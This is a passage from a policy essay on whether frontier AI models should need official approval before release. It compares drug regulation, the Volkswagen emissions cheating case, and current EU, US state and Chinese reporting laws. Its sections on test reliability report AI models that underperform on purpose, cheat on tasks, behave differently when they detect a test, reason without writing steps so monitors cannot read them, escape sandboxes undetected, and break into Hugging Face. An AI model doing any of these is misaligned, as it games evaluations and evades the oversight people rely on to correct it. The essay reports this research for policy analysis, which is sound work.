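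Lawsuits are the main alternative to a gate, and they can reveal a lot because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. But as Tutt argued, they often come too late. Salvador adds that victims may struggle to prove negligence when nobody fully understands a model. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from recording bad results, whereas a developer without a test record could not pass a gate. Countries could use both lawsuits and gates, as they do for drugs.

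Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval regulation is the best policy, even for medicine. For AI, they suggest that governments learn from other forms of regulation and from better tests before building a full approval system. Salvador supports gates, but he too wants better tests, clearer requirements and better tracking of computing power first.

He suggests that in the meantime a government could start with a weaker gate, at which officials read the developer's records and accept them as true. This would be quick and cheap and might lead developers to test more. But the European Chemicals Agency found important gaps in most of the dossiers it examined closely, so officials would need to check at least a sample of the records and refuse approval when they found something missing.

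## Can the tests at an AI approval gate be trusted?

Officials can check a sample of records to find out whether a developer ran its tests and reported them honestly. They also need to know whether the tests measured the right thing. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or the testers may have stopped before the model showed its full ability. The model may also have detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. Car regulators faced this last problem long before AI regulators did.

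### How Volkswagen passed

American and European regulators approved Volkswagen's diesel cars based on laboratory tests, in which each car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. The manufacturer did most of this testing itself, and in the United States the EPA repeated a sample. Because the schedule was always the same, Volkswagen's software could recognise a test, partly because the steering wheel hardly moved. The EPA had portable equipment for measuring emissions on the road, but used it mainly on heavy trucks.

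The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed the problem while hoping to show that diesel cars could be clean. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three of them on American roads. The engineers reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW had mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in the California regulator's own laboratory, so officials would not have found the excess emissions by repeating that test themselves.

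After road tests revealed a discrepancy in the cars' emissions, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and updated the software, but California found in 2015 that the cars still polluted too much. The state and the EPA then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The refusal put pressure on Volkswagen to explain the discrepancy, and the company admitted the deception that September.

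Regulators then made their tests harder to predict. The EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, without saying which. Since September 2017 the European Union has required road tests for new types of car. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in these tests. Since 2020 EU member countries have also had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered. Roadside measurements suggest that diesel cars approved under the new rules pollute much less than earlier ones.

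Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, so a fine could deter other companies and an employee could reveal the scheme. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. In that case no employee has a secret to report, and officials have to find the problem by testing.

### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on a large share of the public internet, including published tests and their answers. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data "contamination". A model that has memorised an answer will score well even if it lacks the skill being tested.

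In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang, Spandan Garg and Roshanak Zilouchian Moghaddam looked for contamination in a popular programming test built from real faults in open-source software. They gave models a description of each fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The best model named the right file up to 76 per cent of the time, compared with a best result of 53 per cent for faults in projects outside the test. A good programmer can guess some file names from a description, but the difference suggests that the models remembered part of the test.

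Contamination affects a regulator's decision differently depending on the test. In a test of hacking ability, it makes a model look more capable than it is, which might lead to unnecessary restrictions. In a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, it makes the model look safer than it is, which is worse.

The usual remedy is to keep the questions unpublished. CAISSI, the American testing centre, did this with DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with the company Scale AI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which typically got half of the answers right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Models also answered most questions even when they had identified them as potentially dangerous.

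With 600 questions, a score of 67 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the test can separate a strong model from an average one but not rank two strong ones. Its questions become less secret with use, so officials would have to keep writing new ones. They would also need to watch for conflicts of interest when they hire help. For example, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, and it builds models that such a test would cover.

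### Testers who stop too early

A capability test shows the minimum a model can do. Someone with better software, more time or more skill might get more out of the same model, and a determined criminal may have all three.

A test's result can depend on how long the model is given. UK AISI, the British testing body, had models try to break into a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, but the median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A tester who stopped after a day would have missed at least half of those successes. Computing cost only $429 per success, so time was a greater constraint than money in this case. UK AISI said that better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results further.

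Some models also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found examples in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at UK AISI and elsewhere, describes an attempt to detect sandbagging. One team trained some of five models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. But further training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full ability. A regulator could use this method only if it had permission to train the model.

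In another exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, failed. Four teams are a small sample, and an objective that researchers hadn't planted might be harder to find. Still, both exercises support giving officials more access than a customer has.

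### When a score does not predict harm

Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous an AI model will be in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this common problem the "evaluation gap".

Two biology studies illustrate the gap between a model's test scores and its practical effect. In 2025 researchers published a written test about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent, while expert virologists scored 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their own specialities. That summer the research group Active Site tested whether AI models could help beginners do laboratory work. It had 153 beginners attempt harmless tasks that involved similar skills, some with access to AI models and the others with only the internet.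 About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The written test would therefore have exaggerated the immediate danger. But so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit from AI, and the AI group did somewhat better at several individual steps. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help beginners more. A regulator could not run an eight-week trial for every new model, but it could run one every year or so to learn what a given written score means in practice.

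Tests before release also miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 1 per cent chance of showing it. Officials would need to test about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the model has 10 million conversations a day with the public, it will fail about 100 times a day.

That is a strong reason to keep testing after release, as UK AISI does with leading systems, according to the UK government. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes two methods that a regulator could require. One is to monitor real use. The other is to give AI agents a large computing budget to search for failures, changing the task after each attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. Neither method gives a dependable failure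 rate, because monitors miss some misbehaviour and agents that search for failures find them more often than ordinary users would.

### Models that recognise a test

Modern models often write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. The best measurement so far found the opposite of what people fear, which is that models will then behave well until release, as Volkswagen's cars did.

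Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six models respect warnings and restrictions, and compared the results with similar situations from real use of OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases and in 5 to 24 per cent of the real situations.

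The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. Those that thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. In a further experiment, telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them a purpose for it, true or false, changed the results a lot. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

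A different model cheated less when told it was being tested, which is the kind of change regulators fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The results come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them tentative.

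Since the error can be in either direction, a regulator cannot correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every score. Comparisons between models may be more reliable, since OpenAI found that models that did better on the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use.

A low rate of misbehaviour is harder to interpret than a high one. The security company Gray Swan measures how often models pass a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Fable 5.2. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates of 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An official can conclude that the models with high rates will cheat under some conditions, but the models with low rates may be either more honest or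 better at noticing the test.

The problem is spreading and growing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost no awareness of tests until recently, but came close to American models within a few months. OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, in a document quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

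One answer is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI has models continue real conversations with personal details removed, but inconsistencies in the simulated parts can still reveal that the situation is artificial. Newer models may also detect tests that seemed realistic to earlier ones. Another approach is to examine and alter a model's internal calculations. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent a situation as artificial, and the model then misbehaved more in some tests. A regulator could ask for results with and without this change and treat a large difference as a warning.

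### Reasoning that nobody can read

Much of the evidence about test awareness comes from the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. Officials can use it to see why a model gave an answer, and developers use automated monitors to scan it for signs of trouble. Both uses depend on the model writing down the reasoning that matters.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to set out how oversight of AI might weaken. UK AISI then tracked the warning signs of this in its tests of unreleased models. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

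In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The models tested before it could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could also decide how to respond to a test without leaving a record of the decision.

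Models have also become better at controlling the reasoning they do write. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this, and called it good news for monitoring, but a later model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. When OpenAI told it to alter its written reasoning in certain ways, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time in reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, Financial Express reported. UK AISI found a similar improvement, although models still struggled to maintain this control over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do when instructed, and UK AISI had no figures on how often models control their reasoning in ordinary use.

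In a further experiment, UK AISI tested monitors with access only to a model's actions. It told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused, and it comes from a version without the usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions, and UK AISI still considers monitoring useful.

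The cause of the decline makes it hard to reverse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and co-authors, examined how different parts of a model's development affect its ability to reason without writing the steps down and its ability to control the reasoning it does write. Models whose initial training made them better at predicting text could do more unwritten reasoning, and some changes to a model's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over written reasoning. Wang and co-authors call these two abilities imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the blogger draganover,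 collects further evidence of the link between better prediction and unwritten reasoning.

Developers are unlikely to give up better prediction, since it also produces much of a model's general ability. A regulator should therefore be careful with a safety case that relies on reading the model's reasoning. The regulator could require the developer to remeasure unwritten reasoning for each new model and to state the level at which the safety case would no longer hold.

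GPT-6 Astra shows why a dossier should include both kinds of result. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but Astra was also better at controlling the text that monitors read.

### Which dangers the tests measure well

Tests are most convincing when the model does the dangerous thing, or something very close to it, under safe conditions. Hacking suits this approach because a model either gets into a simulated network or doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts software vulnerabilities among the risks with robust evidence, and mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the flaws in real software. For risks that depend on future abilities, the evidence comes mostly from modelling, theory and controlled laboratory studies.

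| Danger | What tests before release can measure fairly well | What they measure poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Whether a model can find flaws and break into a simulated network | Success against an alert security team |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Knowledge, and the quality of written advice | Whether a beginner could overcome the practical obstacles |
| Fraud and fake images | Whether a model will produce the material | How many people will misuse it, and how much harm they will do |
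| Manipulation | Whether its arguments change opinions in an experiment | Lasting effects on people who use it every day |
| Loss of human control | Behaviour in staged situations | Behaviour in real ones |

A danger can be well documented even if there is no good test for it. Many victims have reported AI-assisted fraud, for example, but regulators cannot predict from a laboratory test how many more cases a new model will cause.

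The evidence on loss of control has changed fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research published before December 2025, says that the systems of that time lacked the abilities to escape human control. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that a United Nations scientific panel, also co-chaired by Bengio, concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. People stopped the intrusion, but the panel did not think this proved that they could reliably control such agents.

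Drug regulators have an easier task because they mostly know which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a branch of medicine studies the damage cancer drugs can do to the heart. Even for biological products that might spread an infection, specialists know many of the warning signs. A drug can still cause unexpected harm, as thalidomide did, but regulators can then add a test that remains useful for decades because human bodies hardly change.

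AI regulators have to revise their list of dangers as the models change. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes how abilities appeared as the company's models got better at predicting text, measured by log-perplexity (lower is better). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in writing, and models below 0.8 developed transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

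Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to exceed certain prediction scores until their monitoring methods meet a set standard. A regulator could turn such a limit into an approval gate without first listing the new dangers. It would need every developer to measure prediction on the same unpublished text, because scores on different texts are not comparable. The limit would also not cover dangers that come from later training or new tools, so officials would still have to test the finished model.

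## What must AI developers tell regulators under current law?

None of the main AI laws contains a limit like the one Pachocki proposes. The European Union, California and New York require developers to report on their most capable models but let them release those models without official approval. China requires approval before release, but its tests mostly concern what a chatbot says about politics and other sensitive subjects.

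| Law | Who must report | What, and when | Who checks | If a report is missing or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Technical documents on request, a public summary of training data and, for the largest models, risk assessments and serious incidents | The AI Office | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; the Office can also order a model's withdrawal |
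| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | A report at each release, incidents within 15 days and, from large companies, a safety framework and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Much as in California, but incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
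| China's filing rules | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | A security assessment before launch | Provincial and national internet regulators | The service may not launch |

### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Each provider must keep technical documents for the authorities, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", such as hacking, loss of human control and help with biological weapons.

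The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, so officials may hear of a large training run before it ends.

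A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Companies that sign it promise to send a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time they release a model with systemic risks. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that judgement invalid. It must also include a description of the company's tests, random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from those tests, and any reports by outside evaluators. A company that needs more time can send a shorter version first and the full report up to 15 working days later.

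Such a report resembles the dossier that an approval gate would require, but the company can release the model without waiting for an answer. If it uses the extra time, the model could be on sale for three weeks before officials receive the full report. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies outside the Code must still comply with the Act, but have to demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

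Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can even evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. But the developer can go ahead with a release unless officials find a problem and act on it.

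The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the companies that received it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risks got additional questions about their extra duties. A company that gives misleading answers can be fined, and the AI Office can test the model itself if a company's answers are insufficient.

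The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Some may not have been late, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But the duty had applied to new models for a year when officials began asking for the missing summaries. An approval gate would have required a company to supply the summary before selling a new model.

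The AI Office has help from a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. National authorities, which enforce most rules for finished applications, are less prepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about market surveillance, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, the part of the Act closest to pre-market approval, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

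Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office anything.

### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government can check what they say. This approach became the basis of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53.

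California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, these developers must also publish a report on its abilities, limitations and safety assessments, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). EU law covers a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, according to a comparison in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

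The most useful new disclosure for regulators may be the confidential summary that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, covering catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. It includes models that the public may never see. But it contains the company's conclusions rather than the full test record, and the risks can change a lot between summaries.

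Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law's categories apply only if somebody was hurt or a catastrophic risk caused harm. One exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of SB 53 led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment, says California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends more capacity to evaluate models and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research.

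The public cannot yet judge how well the reporting works. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, in early 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system and was giving companies contact details instead. The law keeps incident reports out of public records, and the state will not start publishing anonymous summaries until 2027.

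The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, a provision that ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) noted with approval. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill much closer to SB 53. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide to the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not list the ban among the main requirements.

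New York will have more people to read the reports. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

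### Who may blow the whistle

An employee may know that a report is false long before a regulator does. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. If an employee shows that a company broke this rule, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company.

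SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have none. Late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law also protects only reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would probably not have protected the conversations for which Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him.

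The EU lets a wider group report violations, including engineers, contractors and other people who work with a provider. They can contact the AI Office through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). They can also answer officials' follow-up questions anonymously, which is valuable because a single anonymous tip is often too vague to investigate.

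### Washington's attempts to replace state laws

Most large AI developers operate in several states and would prefer one set of rules. The Trump administration wants to override, or preempt, state laws it considers a burden on the industry. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on high-risk AI systems, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit*. Trump also ordered officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws they consider onerous. The order cannot repeal state laws, so SB 53 remains in force.

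In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also offered CAISSI $300 million over three years, or ten times its current budget each year. In return, states would have been barred for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

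The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Several cleared the House Science Committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 23 July, the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the rules for frontier models. It would require incident reports and outside audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

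This emergency power would cover unreleased models, unlike a gate just before release. But the government would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, probably using information from the company it wanted to stop. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But it covers systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied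 to it.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but lawmakers still disagree about federal preemption of state AI laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws. For now, the main national commitments are voluntary. In September, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump that calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety.

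### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has had an approval gate for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots open to the public. The company assesses its service and applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials there review the documents and can try the service before the national office makes the final decision. The process is formally a filing, but a company cannot launch without a filing number, so officials can block a service by withholding one.

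A 2024 technical standard sets out what the company must test. The company must check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96 per cent of them must be acceptable. It must also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions, which stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every difficult subject.

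The standard lists 31 risks, including calls to overthrow the state, separatism, ethnic discrimination, obscenity, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. Most of them concern content, and the list includes no test of whether a model can break into a computer network or escape its developer's control.

Companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the regulator. The total on 30 June was 988, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler local registration because they use a model that already has a filing. These products must display the model's name and number, so officials can trace a fault in one model to the products built on it. The regulator's notices list only successful filings, so no one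 can calculate from them how often companies fail or withdraw.

China's experience weakens the argument that an approval gate must be too slow for AI. The regulator was able to complete 133 filings in September and October because the tests are short and standard, and nobody has to work out what an unfamiliar ability might lead to. A gate for hacking or weapons risks would take more time and expertise per model, but would cover far fewer models.

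The system also leaves officials unaware of much that happens inside a company. The rules exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without filing anything. China's approval gate gives officials detailed evidence about political speech because they chose to ask for it.

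### What reporting achieves without a veto

Reporting duties have made companies put their safety frameworks in writing. Before 2026, an American developer could choose whether to have one and could ignore it without breaking any law. A large developer in California now risks a fine if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

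The law's weakness is that each company sets its own standard. A vague promise is hard to break, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. ARI, an advocacy group, therefore wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce minimum safety standards.

American fines are also small for these companies. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion expects that an honest incident report would delay its next product by a month and cost it $100 million in sales. California's maximum fine for hiding the incident is $1 million, so even if the developer were sure to be caught, the fine alone would be too small to make reporting worthwhile. The EU's limit of 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million for the same company, enough to deter it from hiding the incident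 if it thought the chance of being caught was above about one in six. Under either law, the developer would also have to consider its reputation and the risk of lawsuits.

Reporting requirements work better than release gates for models that a company never releases. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so officials at a release gate might never have received an application for it, or would have lost their main leverage once the company withdrew the application. A duty to report on internal use would still apply if employees were using the model, and reports of its failures could help officials examine the next model.

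People can also be more candid in a report than in an application, because less depends on the report. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, and the FAA generally does not punish unintentional violations that they report promptly. The system has collected well over a million reports, many about near misses that nobody else would have known of. AI developers might report near misses more freely to an office that could not delay their next release. But that office would need a way to pass urgent warnings to officials who could delay it.

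Finally, reporting is cheap and quick. A quarterly summary might take a few employees a week or two, and no customer has to wait for it. Governments can therefore require reports from many more companies than they could fully review. If the reports show which models are most dangerous, a small agency can focus its tests on those. Reports are less useful for this if nobody reads or checks them.

### Audits and lawsuits

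Outside auditors could do much of that checking without a large government staff. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from the start of 2027, while California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws that create a framework for AI audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws also set standards for auditors' independence.

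The FRONTIER Act would go further by licensing competing organisations to judge whether a developer has adequately reduced catastrophic risks. The government could revoke an organisation's licence if its work proved poor. Fathom argues that competing organisations can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a law.

Competition could also make auditors lenient if developers choose and pay them. The threat of losing a licence may not prevent this, because catastrophes are rare and an auditor could approve careless developers for years before an accident exposed the auditor. AI laws could instead have the regulator assign auditors, pay them from a common fund and recheck a sample of their work, as in the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

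Lawsuits give developers a reason to be careful even when officials know very little. Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Lawsuits suit a case like Hugging Face, where the victim knew it had been attacked and a company could afford to pay for the damage. A developer that expects to pay for such break-ins may look for weaknesses that no regulator has thought of. Required reports could also help in these lawsuits, because a victim might use a company's published promises as evidence of what it should have done.

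Liability is much weaker against the largest risks. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $1 billion, so removing the risk is worth up to that much. But a developer with $200 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $200 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more on prevention even if it knows the odds exactly. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but an insurer would need to estimate the risk and might refuse to cover the full trillion. A regulator with a veto could require the developer to remove the danger before release, regardless of how much the developer could pay in damages.

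## What have the American and British governments learned from testing models before release?

Neither the United States nor Britain has a law that gives a regulator this kind of veto over frontier models. Both governments still test many of these models before release, because the developers let them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's CAISI do most of this testing.

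### What the testers see

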